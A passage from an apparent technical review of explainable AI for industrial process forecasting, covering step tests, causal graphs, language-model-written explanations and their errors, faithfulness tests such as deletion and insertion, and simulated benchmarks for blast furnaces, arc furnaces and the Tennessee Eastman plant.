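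If a plant has no physical model, staff can measure the effect directly with a step test, in which they deliberately change one setting and record what happens. Siang and colleagues recommend a detailed plan, agreed with plant staff, to limit the disruption.

Another option is to leave the operators in control and add small random changes. After operators choose a coal rate, software could add or remove 2 kg with equal probability. Disturbances are equally likely in both cases, so their effects average out. In the furnace example, the iron would be 8 degrees warmer on average after an addition than after a removal. Dividing by the 4 kg difference gives the true effect of 2 degrees per kilogram. Desai and colleagues added changes in the same way in their own example and obtained 0.990, close to the true value of 1.

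Such a test takes a long time in a slow process. If the temperature normally varies by about 10 degrees, 50 heads and 50 tails would give an estimate of 2 degrees per kilogram with a standard error of 0.5. At eight hours per toss, the test would last 33 days. Engineers would also have to limit the changes for safety.

Changing a controller's target can supply similar information. *Causality-Informed Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2023) reports a test on a simulated tubular furnace whose controller stayed on while its temperature target varied between 360 and 366 °C. The method also prevents forecasts from depending on later control moves, a constraint that proved useful in the test. That constraint alone would not be enough in the coal example, because the coal already comes first.

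A causal graph, which shows which variables affect which others, can rule out some bad advice before any test. Siang and colleagues suggest drawing it partly from the plant's piping diagrams. The graph can separate what operators set, such as the coal rate, from what they can only observe. *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a method that uses such a graph and holds outside influences fixed while it changes the rest of the input. The method reached the desired prediction less often than two competing methods, probably in part because it excluded changes that nobody can make.

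Researchers are also trying to infer causal graphs from plant data. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) first uses SHAP to select the most influential variables, then applies causal discovery algorithms to map how faults spread between them. The first step could discard a variable that the second needs. In the furnace example, coal alone predicts the temperature perfectly, so SHAP might assign no importance to a sensor that measures the disturbance. The causal discovery step would then have data only on coal and temperature, and could not discover that the disturbance drives both.

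Checking an inferred graph is difficult because the full set of causes in a real plant is rarely known. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) therefore provides simulated batch processes in which the causes of a chosen variable are known. The simulations include delays, measurement errors, slow drift and batches made from the same lot of raw material. A cause can also be stronger for one product grade than for another, so a graph inferred from one grade may give the wrong adjustment size for another.

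## Explanations in words

REHAU's staff wanted operators to be able to read two or three sentences on request, but most explanation methods produce scores and charts. The simplest way to turn scores into sentences is a template. Suppose a blast-furnace model forecasts 1,480 °C, 25 degrees below its usual forecast, and the coal rate one to two hours ago has a score of −15. A template could give:

*The forecast is 25 °C lower than usual. The coal rate one to two hours ago accounts for 15 °C of this.*

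A more natural version would be "The furnace is cooling because operators cut the coal." An operator can understand this without knowing what attributions are, but it makes a claim about the furnace, whereas the template only describes the model's calculation. The attribution scores alone cannot support that claim.

### TSXplain: sentences from rules

In 2019, Munir and colleagues designed TSXplain to describe in English why a network had classified a series as anomalous. It works as follows:

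1. Gradients of the network's output show which readings influenced it most.
2. The software calculates statistical features of these readings and of the whole series, such as peaks and sudden shifts in the average.
3. Hand-written rules turn the features into sentences, with a simple version for novices and a detailed one for experts.
4. The software replaces the cited readings with a straight line between their neighbours and runs the network again. If the classification changes to normal, the text states high confidence in the explanation. Otherwise it states low confidence.

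The team ran this removal check on synthetic series of pressure, torque and temperature, in which single readings of torque or temperature were abnormal. The classification flipped in 73.0% of 1,511 anomalous series that the network had classified correctly, and in 87.3% when the software also replaced one reading on either side.

These series are an easy case because removing the one abnormal reading makes the series normal. But a forecast of cold iron may depend on hours of readings from several sensors. The check also tests only which readings the explanation picks, not how it describes them. A sentence may correctly describe a reading as the highest peak in the series even if the network responded to a different feature of that reading.

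Seven experts and six novices rated the explanations of 20 of the synthetic series. Most ratings were favourable, but experts rated the explanation insufficient in 20% of their answers and novices in 22.5% of theirs. (The percentages presumably refer to answers, since 22.5% of six people is not a whole number.) The participants could compare the text with the series but not with the network's calculation, so a rating of "correct" meant only that they found the explanation plausible.

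Munir and colleagues avoided using a second neural network to write the text because it would have been opaque too. Engineers therefore have to write new rules and choose new features for each task. A language model saves them this work but adds the opacity that the team wanted to avoid.

### Plausible accounts of a forecast

A language model can write a convincing explanation without any information about how the forecaster works. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 only a series and its forecast, and had it write a text connecting them. The paper then measured how well GPT-4, in place of a human reader, could predict the forecast from the series and the text.

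The texts reduced the reader's error, for example from 0.455 to 0.291 (on a scale from 0 to 2) for the forecaster DeepAR on yearly tourism data. But a text explaining a random forecast reduced it to 0.341, which is 70% of that improvement, and for another forecaster, Moirai, such a text gave 91% of the improvement. Most of the benefit probably came from the description of the past series, which both kinds of text contained. A text can also help the reader by describing the forecast, for example as levelling off, without giving a reason for it.

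When a statistical detector finds a fault in the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a description of the process and the six variables that contributed most to the alarm. The model then names three likely causes from a list of 15. The detector caught 11 faults. GPT-4o's three causes included the right one, or one with the same symptoms, for seven of them, and o1-preview's did for nine.

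One of the failures involved a fault in which the temperature of a feed stream fluctuated. OpenAI's o1-preview attributed the fault to a slow deterioration of the chemical reaction and explained step by step how this would have changed all six variables. The explanation made chemical sense but was wrong. According to Khan and colleagues, the detector had not selected any variable directly linked to the true cause, so the language model based its explanation on the variables it had. An operator could not have told from the wording that this report was less reliable than the correct ones.

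### Misreported scores

A language model may report scores wrongly even when it is given the correct ones. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the three highest SHAP scores for each of 400 predictions about borrowers, employees and students. They compared the models' texts with the scores. The table shows the percentage of statements that were correct.

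| Language model | Value of the input | Direction of its effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

If errors in direction were independent, about one in six GPT-4.1 texts would have at least one of its three directions wrong, compared with one in 24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

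In 86% of the errors in direction, the text presented an input that had favoured a good outcome as a reason for the bad one. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour in the employee data, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases because its prior associations overrode the score.

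The study used no plant data, but the same tendency could be especially harmful in a plant. If a furnace model has learned the operators' coal habit, its scores show extra coal lowering the forecast. A language model trained on metallurgy textbooks might well write that the coal raised the forecast, and because that sounds sensible, it would hide the reversed sign.

### A forecaster combined with plant documents

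Ben Yosef connected his gas-plant forecaster to GPT-4.1. When the forecaster predicts that a measurement will exceed its limit within 12 minutes, the language model receives the forecast and the previous 96 minutes of readings. It then writes a report with a root cause, corrective actions and the smallest cut in flow that would prevent the violation. The software also searches a small library of documents, split into passages of about 1,000 characters, and adds the most relevant passages to the request.

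He produced six versions of the report on a single event, adding more information each time. One process expert judged them.

- **No added information:** accurate, but it told her nothing new.
- **A description of the process:** more specific about which systems were involved, but she found a claim about fouling poorly supported.
- **A guide to root-cause analysis:** better at finding plausible reasons.
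- **A textbook on the process:** a clearer justification for the cut in flow, although she could not easily judge the accuracy of the prediction.
- **Handbooks on instruments:** useful attention to instrumentation.
- **The forecaster's own weights and a what-if simulation:** the most significant change, because it distinguished between the plant's parallel production lines.

This is weak evidence that the added documents help. The expert compared each report with the previous one, which was made with less information, so she may have expected improvement. There was only one event, and Ben Yosef did not connect the system to a working plant.

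The first five reports contained no information about how the forecaster had reached its result, so their root-cause analyses could describe only the process, no matter how many textbooks the language model had. The sixth report included the forecaster's weights, but the expert found its root-cause analysis much like those in the previous two, apart from the production lines.

The recommended action also could not be taken in time. In the simulation, cutting the flow at 12:43 would prevent a violation at 13:13, but a model that forecasts 12 minutes ahead cannot predict that violation before 13:01, 18 minutes too late for the cut. The expert's comments do not mention this. A well-written plan with exact times and quantities can look ready to use even when nobody could carry it out.

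### Detectors that decide and a language model that writes

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, takes the decision away from the language model. Fixed statistical detectors examine an unusual reading and decide whether the process changed, the instrument is faulty or the data became corrupted on the way. They can also leave the cause undetermined. A language model running on a local computer receives the decision, the evidence and a list of permitted next checks, and writes a short explanation. The operator sees it only if it passes six rules:

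1. It has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the detectors chose.
3. Every number in it occurs in the evidence or other facts supplied, allowing for rounding.
4. The recommended check is one of the two permitted for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. It has at most 80 words.

If a text fails any rule, the software shows a template filled with the same facts.

Klymenko tested four language models on 260 simulated incidents involving a tank level or a vessel temperature. He ran one of the models in two software frameworks, for a total of 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 satisfied the rules, and the other four failed only because they lacked a closing bracket. He also asked the language models to find the cause of each incident themselves, first from the detectors' evidence and then from the raw readings.

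| | Explanations quoting a measurement | Median time | Correct cause from evidence | Correct cause from readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 14% | 0.23 s | 51.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 15% | 0.47 s | 59.2% | 38.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 45% | 0.61 s | 46.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 65% | 14.7 s | 52.3% | 41.2% |
| Detectors | – | – | – | 90.0% |

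The detectors were far more accurate than any of the language models. Two of the models attributed nearly every incident to the instrument when given the raw readings.

Although 99.7% of the explanations passed, not all of those were good. Klymenko read 50 accepted texts and rated 46 as faithful to the evidence. All four failures came from the smaller Qwen model, which had written 20 of the 50. Three of them described growing noise as a constant error in the instrument. Two other texts gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the time a value had been stuck. The rule on numbers could not catch this mistake because the 40 seconds appeared in the facts. Most of the Llama texts in the sample only restated the definition of the cause, which is safe but gives an operator little to check.

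The rules also cannot correct the detectors' mistakes. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted text for those incidents gave the wrong cause, as the rules required. Letting the language model overrule the detectors would have introduced more errors than it corrected. The smaller Qwen model found the true cause in nine of those 26 incidents, but it disagreed with the detectors in 89 of the 234 they had got right.

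Klymenko tested the software's response to a failing model server by simulating server errors, refused requests, a long silence and an unreadable reply. In all 40 trials the operator would have received the template within 10.3 seconds, but the software waited only three seconds for each reply. In the main experiment it allowed 120 seconds per reply and 300 in total, so an operator could wait minutes for the template with those settings. Klymenko suggests showing the template immediately and replacing it when the better text arrives.

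The incidents were synthetic, and only the developer rated the texts. All four language models were small enough to run on one graphics card, so the results don't show whether a stronger model could make the decision.

### Stronger language models as a second opinion

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process. On average, they diagnosed 64.7% of the runs correctly from a numerical summary. Adding a simple statistical model's prediction to the summary raised this to 77.4%, but the statistical model alone scored 83.3%.

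At least one of the two, the language model or the statistical model, was right in 92.8% of cases, so choosing well between them could have been more accurate than relying on either. The language models mostly failed by keeping their own wrong answers. They failed to accept a correct prediction in 140 of 295 cases, but gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 15 of 99. Telling them to weigh both sources lowered average accuracy slightly, to 76.1%. More reasoning effort made four of the models more accurate on their own, but did not clearly close the gap to the better source.

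Data from oil wells, most of it real, shows similar limits. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (Lopes, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) tests a large Qwen model that received summary statistics from four sensors and profiles of nine kinds of fault. Working alone, the model ranked the right fault first in 35.1% of cases. When it checked proposed labels, it accepted 100 of 149 correct ones and 10 of 38 wrong ones, and each time it wrote a justification based on the sensors.

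Lopes and colleagues report that 91% of the accepted labels were correct, but about 80% of the proposed labels were already correct. If only half of the proposed labels had been correct, about 72% of the accepted ones would have been. The wrong labels were also chosen at random, which probably made them easier to reject than a classifier's typical mistakes.

Both studies evaluated the diagnosis rather than the accuracy of the accompanying text. They still matter for explanations because a language model that rejects a correct forecast will usually give a persuasive reason.

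### Comparing the safeguards

One safeguard is to limit what the language model receives. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) found that language models diagnose faults best from summary statistics, which fits Klymenko's poor results with raw readings. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini received only the fault, the equipment and the required action, taken from a structured description of a small process plant. A qualitative check found no invented equipment or faults in its output.

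Software can also compare the finished text with the scores. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the rank, direction and value that the text gives for each input. The software checks these against the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. This would catch the reversed coal effect, which Klymenko's rules would miss because they do not check direction. The extraction can also fail, though a similar extractor used by Van den Bulck and colleagues was fully correct for 94 of 100 texts.

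| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Invented numbers, causes and equipment | Wrong scores or decisions; generic wording |
| Restricted input | Most invented equipment and causes | Misreading of the facts supplied |
| Klymenko's rules | A different cause, a new number or an unsuitable check | A correct number with the wrong meaning |
| Comparison with the scores | Wrong values, directions and order | Mistakes in extraction; scores that are themselves wrong |
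| Retrieved documents | Some mistakes about the plant | A sound account of the process that has nothing to do with the forecast |
| Removal of the cited readings | Citing readings that made no difference | A wrong description of those readings |

A score for writing quality cannot replace these checks. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026), one language model graded fault reports written by others. One report received the top mark of 5 for quality although it named the true fault only as an alternative. It gave its confidence as about 30% and included advice to check for the other fault as well. This is more useful than a confident wrong answer, but the grade reflects clarity and caution, not whether the first diagnosis was right.

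Some designs give the language model only the difficult decisions. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a water-treatment test-bed in which learned rules settle the clear cases. A language model explains these results and decides the ambiguous cases. Kim's results are a reason for caution, since an operator would get a fluent answer just where the evidence is weakest. In those cases, it may be better to show "undetermined" with a suggested check.

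Klymenko's design would need two additions before a plant could use it for a neural forecast. His detectors base their decisions on the evidence they report, whereas an attribution only estimates what a network computed. The software should therefore remove the cited readings and rerun the forecast before any text is written, and the rules should also check the direction and time of each effect. For the blast furnace, the permitted sentence would then be "the coal rate one to two hours ago lowered the forecast by 15 °C". The language model could make this sentence easier to read, but could not turn it into a claim about why the furnace is cooling.

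## Do the explanations match the model and the process?

The statement "the coal rate lowered the forecast by 15 °C" can mislead an engineer in two ways. The network may not have used the coal rate that way, which makes the explanation unfaithful to the model. Or the explanation may be faithful, but the model is wrong about how coal affects the furnace. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the same distinction between the inputs that influence a model and the inputs that determine the real outcome.

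Whether an explanation matches the model and whether it matches the process need separate tests. A network that has learned the operators' habit of adding coal when the iron is cooling will forecast colder iron when coal is added. An explanation that shows this link is faithful to the model, even though extra coal actually warms the iron. An explanation in which extra coal raises the forecast temperature fits the process but misdescribes the model. An engineer who judges both by her knowledge of furnaces will reject the accurate explanation and accept the false one, so she will miss the model's fault.

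### Deletion and insertion tests

To test faithfulness, researchers usually extend the removal check from a single input to a whole ranking. Suppose a furnace model forecasts 1,480 °C instead of its usual 1,505 °C, and an explanation ranks the coal rate first and the hot air temperature second. A deletion test first replaces the coal readings with normal ones, which raises the forecast to 1,495 °C. It then replaces the air temperature readings too, which raises the forecast to 1,501 °C. An insertion test starts with every reading at its normal value and a forecast of 1,505 °C. Restoring the actual coal readings lowers the forecast to 1,490 °C, and then restoring the actual air temperature readings lowers it to 1,484 °C. In both tests, a good ranking moves the forecast further in the first few steps than a random ranking would.

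Deletion and insertion tests are both worth running, because each can miss an input that the other detects. If a model responds to the hotter of two thermometers, deleting one changes nothing, but inserting it alone restores the whole forecast. If a model has learned that a burner needs both fuel and air, deleting either has the full effect, while inserting either alone has none.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies both tests to 30 series chosen at random from 174,685. On average, the attributions passed, with p-values below 0.001 for deletion and below 0.01 for insertion. They passed again with each of five random draws of background data. But the deletion effect varied so much between series that its standard deviation was about as large as its mean. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one series in six would show no effect or a reversed one. An engineer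 deciding about tonight's forecast can't rely on this average, so she should have the software run the tests on that forecast.

### When removing values misleads

The unrealistic inputs that distort attributions can distort these tests too. If the software replaces ten minutes of a steady 300 °C wall temperature with the yearly average of 260 °C, the sudden dip may change the network's forecast sharply, and the explanation will then appear to have found an important moment.

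Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, warn that a model's accuracy may fall after such a replacement because the altered data are unfamiliar to it, not because the replaced readings mattered. They mention an earlier proposal to retrain the model after each replacement. This avoids unfamiliar inputs but tests a different model, which may have learned to use a duplicate sensor instead. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that many attribution methods also break the links between sensors and over time, so a method and a test can agree even when both are wrong.

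Kim and Park measured how much the forecast error grew, which depends on the real process as well as the model. If a network relies on a faulty sensor, replacing that sensor's readings may make the forecast more accurate, so an explanation that correctly named the sensor would score lower. The change in the forecast itself is a better measure of faithfulness to the model.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, designed a more careful test for forecasts. They keep each series' level and scale fixed and replace deleted readings with a neutral reference, such as the model's own daily pattern. The test measures how far the forecast moves when the software deletes the top-ranked inputs, and how far it moves when the software keeps only those inputs. It expresses both movements as a share of the movement when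 every input is missing:

score = movement after deleting the top inputs − movement after keeping only the top inputs

A score near 1 means the top inputs account for almost the whole forecast. A blast furnace has no daily pattern as regular as electricity demand's, so a plant would need another source of realistic replacements, such as readings from similar past episodes.

Even on this test, the score depends on more than whether an explanation is accurate. DLinear, one of the models Zheng and colleagues tested, is linear, so its attributions follow exactly from its weights. They still scored only 0.39 on one dataset, because the model draws on the whole window and no small set of readings determines the forecast. A version of the team's own model whose explanation included every input scored a perfect 1.0, which the team calls vacuous. Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations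 of the same model that name the same number of inputs.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems with artificial data in which they know the important readings. In 2020, Ismail and colleagues generated 70 datasets, typically with 50 series and 50 time steps, and placed a signal in known series at known time steps. They trained four types of network to classify the data with over 95% accuracy and applied ten attribution methods. Most methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every series at those times. In a plant, an engineer could learn from such an explanation when something happened but not which sensor to check.

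The benchmark results also suggest that deletion tests can be misleading. The methods whose highlighted cells caused the steepest loss of accuracy when masked usually had the lowest precision and recall against the known signal. With an LSTM, the type of network used at POSCO, masking the highlighted cells had much the same effect as masking cells at random.

Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the time steps first and then the series within the important steps. For plain gradients, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, from 0.33 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.23 to 0.34 on another. It also took much more computing time.

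Later work confirms that the two kinds of test can disagree. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, added a single pattern, such as a pulse or a shift in level, to noisy series of 150 steps. They compared a deletion-type score with a score for how well a method located the pattern. The two scores were weakly correlated and often differed on which of two classes a method explained better. In seven of the eight datasets, the methods located larger or longer patterns better. If the same holds in a plant, a good average score may hide poor results on small disturbances, where an early warning would be most useful.

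Those benchmarks concern classification, so the most relevant recent test is by Zheng and colleagues, whose models forecast. Each artificial sample has four series of 96 steps, and the model forecasts the next 24. About half of the series contain an event that affects the future values, either a six-step pulse or a 24-step ramp. A harder version adds a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the series as a decoy.

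The table's first three numeric columns give the deletion-and-keeping score on real data. The last three give the probability that a reading from the planted event ranks above another reading, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Explanation | Transformer, hourly | Transformer, 15 min | Weather | Pulse | Pulse with decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own selection | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
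| Occlusion | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| PatchDecomp's own contributions | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's own weights | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Random | −0.68 | −0.55 | −0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IB-Forecast, the team's own model, selects a small share of the input and calculates the forecast from only that selection and each series' level, scale and daily pattern. On the five main datasets, it was about as accurate as the leading opaque models. Its lead on the artificial data is less impressive than it looks, because the team built those data to match the model's assumptions.

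Among the methods that explain an existing model, occlusion performed best on the artificial data. It replaces one block of readings at a time and records how far the forecast moves. The deletion test does nearly the same thing, which gives occlusion an advantage there, so its results on the planted events are better evidence. Occlusion is also simple enough for a plant to try on the model it already has.

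The results for the Temporal Fusion Transformer matter because the operators at Södra saw weights from a model of this type. In the planted tests, its weights were close to chance. On the hourly transformer data, keeping only the top-weighted readings moved the forecast more than twice as far as removing everything. However, Zheng and colleagues combined the weights for series and time steps into one map and left out parts of the original design that their data did not need. In the tests by Hertel and colleagues, which scored broad groups of inputs, the same type of model did about as well as one of the SHAP methods. Its weights may therefore help rank whole sensors but fail to locate individual readings. Nobody has published such a test on the Södra model.

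The decoy shows how easily a benchmark can confuse whether an explanation matches the model with whether it matches the process. PatchDecomp's score fell from 0.90 to 0.82 when the decoy appeared, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the forecaster using the decoy. If so, an explanation that highlights the decoy is faithful to the model, but the benchmark marks it as wrong. With a weaker penalty on using extra information, IB-Forecast itself selected the decoy, and its score dropped to between 0.09 and 0.36. Its explanation would then have been faithful to a model that was relying on an input it should have ignored.

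All the methods did worst on the ramp, except the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which was close to chance throughout. The low scores are partly due to the benchmark, which marks all 24 steps as important although the model needs only enough of them to measure the rise. But many disturbances in a furnace or a digester are slow ramps, so high scores on pulses are a poor guide to how well a method will work on those processes.

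Miró-Nicolau and colleagues wanted to check explanations against the model alone. They created data from which software can remove a component without leaving an unnatural gap, and they defined the component's true importance as the resulting change in the model's output. They tested nine widely used explanation methods on images, tables and time series and found significant limitations. Their test shows whether an explanation matches the model only if one accepts their definition of importance. By that definition, two thermometers with identical readings would both have zero importance in a model that responds to the higher reading, because removing either one would leave the output unchanged.

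### A simulated arc furnace

None of these benchmarks contains a process plant. *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues, 2024) used a chemical simulation of an electric arc furnace. The team came from Graz University of Technology, the Austrian steelmaker voestalpine and the research company K1-MET. They varied six inputs, including arc power and the rates of oxygen and carbon injection. At each tapping, when the molten steel leaves the furnace, they recorded the share of carbon in the steel. About a week of simulation gave roughly 10,000 tappings.

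The team had rewritten the simulation in software that calculates derivatives, so they knew the true sensitivities, meaning how much a slight change in each input would have changed the carbon at each tapping. Comparing an explanation with these sensitivities tests how well it matches the process. A low score can come from a poor model, a poor explanation or both.

The scoring works as follows:

1. Multiply the explanation's score for each input by the input's present value.
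2. Within each tapping, rescale the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Do the same with the true sensitivities.
4. Average the squared differences between the two sets and subtract the average from 1.

As a formula, with n tappings and d inputs,

s = 1 − (1/nd) Σ (w − w*)²

where w is a rescaled score, w* is the rescaled true value, and the sum runs over all inputs and tappings. A perfect explanation scores 1. To find the score of a worthless one, the team replaced either the training inputs or the test inputs with noise. Most of the results fell between about 0.45 and 0.6, and the team put the random baseline at around 0.55.

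They measured that baseline on a toy problem with two inputs, not on the furnace. There, the rescaling always turns one score into 0 and the other into 1, so s is the share of cases in which the explanation ranks the two inputs correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. With six inputs whose scores are spread evenly between the lowest and the highest, guessing would give about 0.72. A furnace score of 0.7 may therefore be no better than chance.

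Kantz and colleagues compared five methods while adding increasing amounts of noise to the training data. The two methods that average the model's slopes over similar tappings recovered the true sensitivities very well, even with noisy data, as long as the model remained accurate. A single slope was less reliable. LIME and SHAP failed to recover the sensitivities, and on the toy problem they failed even without noise.

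The team acknowledges that its score favours methods that measure sensitivity, which partly explains the low results for LIME and SHAP. For example, suppose a forecast rises by 3 for each unit of input A and by 1 for each unit of input B. Both inputs are normally at 10, but today A is 11 and B is 15. A sensitivity measure ranks A first, while SHAP, measured against the normal values, ranks B first because B adds 5 to today's forecast and A adds 3.

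| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution to today's forecast | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Sensitivity × present value | 33 | 15 |
| The same, rescaled (the "true" answer) | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution × present value | 33 | 75 |
| The same, rescaled (SHAP's answer) | 0 | 1 |

A has the higher sensitivity, but B contributes more today because it is further from normal. SHAP reports both contributions correctly but gets a score of 0, the worst possible. LIME can estimate slopes, but Kantz and colleagues used its default settings. In the standard software for tables, those settings sort each input into ranges, so a coefficient describes the effect of being in a range rather than the effect of a small change.

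The study therefore shows that an engineer should not read SHAP or default LIME scores as the effect of adjusting a setting. Slopes averaged over similar cases are a better choice for estimating what a little more oxygen would do. To learn why today's forecast is unusual, she needs contributions. The study did not test these fairly, so it does not show that SHAP gets them wrong.

Its results also don't apply directly to a deep forecaster. The published furnace results all come from LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees. LightGBM's output changes in steps, which may be why averaging the slopes helped so much. The data had one row per tapping, with no window of past readings and no forecast horizon, so the results don't cover timing. Because the team set the inputs itself, the data contained nothing like the operators' coal habit, which can reverse the sign of a learned sensitivity.

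### The Tennessee Eastman comparison

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, posted in February 2026, tests whether integrated gradients and SHAP agree with each other and with knowledge of the process. The model is an LSTM that identifies faults in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant rather than making forecasts. The researchers averaged the attributions for each fault over the first 100 samples after it began.

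The two methods mostly ranked the same variables highest. For a disturbance in the reactor's cooling-water temperature, the top variables in both were the reactor temperature, the cooling-water valve and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor. The methods differed on four faults, and the detailed scores for one of them, a random change in a feed stream's composition, show how large the difference can be.

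| Variable | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of water leaving the reactor's cooling system | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Reactor cooling-water valve | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Compressor work | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Temperature of water leaving the separator's cooling system | −0.24 | 2.28 |

The classifier recognised this fault with 99% accuracy, but integrated gradients and SHAP still explained it differently. An engineer using integrated gradients would have started at the reactor, and one using SHAP at the compressor. The researchers consider SHAP more informative here because the variables it highlighted had moved further from normal. That supports SHAP as a description of the disturbance, but it doesn't show which variables the classifier used. A deletion test could have helped settle that.

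The researchers judge that the methods mostly pointed to the right part of the plant. When one reactant's feed was lost, for example, both methods highlighted the valve that controls that feed. But the standard was lenient. The researchers list 18 faults by the area they affect and assign 13 to the reactor, directly or indirectly, including three that begin in the condenser. A method that always named the reactor's temperature and cooling would have looked reasonable for most of these faults.

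The plant's controllers add to the difficulty because they respond to many disturbances by adjusting the reactor, so its variables move even when the fault began elsewhere. In the example of the lost feed, a controller moves the valve to compensate. The attribution points to the right pipe, but an engineer could easily blame a valve that is working properly.

Even in this simulation, there is no agreed account of how each fault spreads. In *Interpretable Propagation Path Neural Network for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Nguyen and Chioua built a network whose internal connections follow the paths along which faults spread. They found no established paths, so they limited their work to eight faults for which earlier papers had inferred one from data. Their network reached 92.9% accuracy on the test data, compared with 95.5% for one that used the layout of the whole plant. Its explanations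 are easier to read, but they can be no better than the inferred paths.

### How much of the evidence is simulated

Di Bonito, Campanile and colleagues (2024), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Process Engineering*, reviewed 100 papers published up to August 2024. About 40% used industrial data. The rest used data from laboratories, simulations, the literature or several sources combined. The reviewers explain that companies collect plenty of data but very rarely share it. Only 55 of the 100 papers assessed how well the AI performed together with its explanation method. The reviewers count aerospace and mechanical applications as process engineering, so their figures are only a rough guide to steel or pulp.

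Explanations are easier to check in a simulation, because the true contribution or sensitivity of each sensor is almost never known in a working plant. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested ShaTS on staged attacks on a water-treatment plant, a rare case where the causes were known in real equipment. But simulated sensor data tends to be cleaner than real data, and simulated plants leave out much of what operators do. Because simulation is the easier test, a method that fails there will probably fail in a plant too, but one that succeeds may still fail in a plant.

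A plant with a physical model, such as JFE Steel's model of its blast furnace, could build a more useful test. Engineers could simulate disturbances with known lags, include the operators' usual responses, and train the same type of network they use for real forecasts. They could then check whether the explanation identifies the right sensor at the right time. This would come close to the absolute reference that Schockaert and colleagues said they needed before offering explanations to process engineers.

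### What an engineer may conclude

The claim an engineer can make depends on which test the attribution has passed.

| Test passed | What she may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion on this forecast, with realistic replacements | The model relied on these readings, so their instruments are worth checking | Whether the readings are correct, and whether they reflect the cause of the problem |
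| Known answers in artificial data, with the same type of network | The method can find events of the kind tested | Whether this particular explanation is right |
| True sensitivities from a simulation or a step test | Adjusting this input has roughly this effect, within the range tested | Why today's forecast is unusual |
| Agreement with process knowledge only | The explanation is plausible | Whether the model works that way |

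An engineer deciding whether to stop production should first test whether the readings cited in the explanation affect the forecast. If they barely do, she should disregard the explanation, however sensible it sounds. If they do affect the forecast but in a way that contradicts how the process works, such as extra coal lowering the forecast temperature, she has reason to doubt the model. She should then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as another measurement of the iron, before acting on the forecast.

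## Do explanations help plant staff?

Even an explanation that matches the model doesn't help an operator who misreads it or never looks at it. Researchers therefore have to test explanations with people, and they have measured five different outcomes. Suppose a display at a pulp digester shows a forecast kappa number of 34, above the target zone, and lists wood moisture as the main reason.

- The operator likes the explanation if she calls it helpful or says that it increases her trust.
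- She understands it if she can say what the score for wood moisture means.
- She can predict the model's output if someone hides the 34 and she can work out roughly what the model forecasts from the explanation. Researchers call this forward simulatability.
- She relies on the model appropriately if she follows its forecasts when they are right and disregards them when they are wrong.
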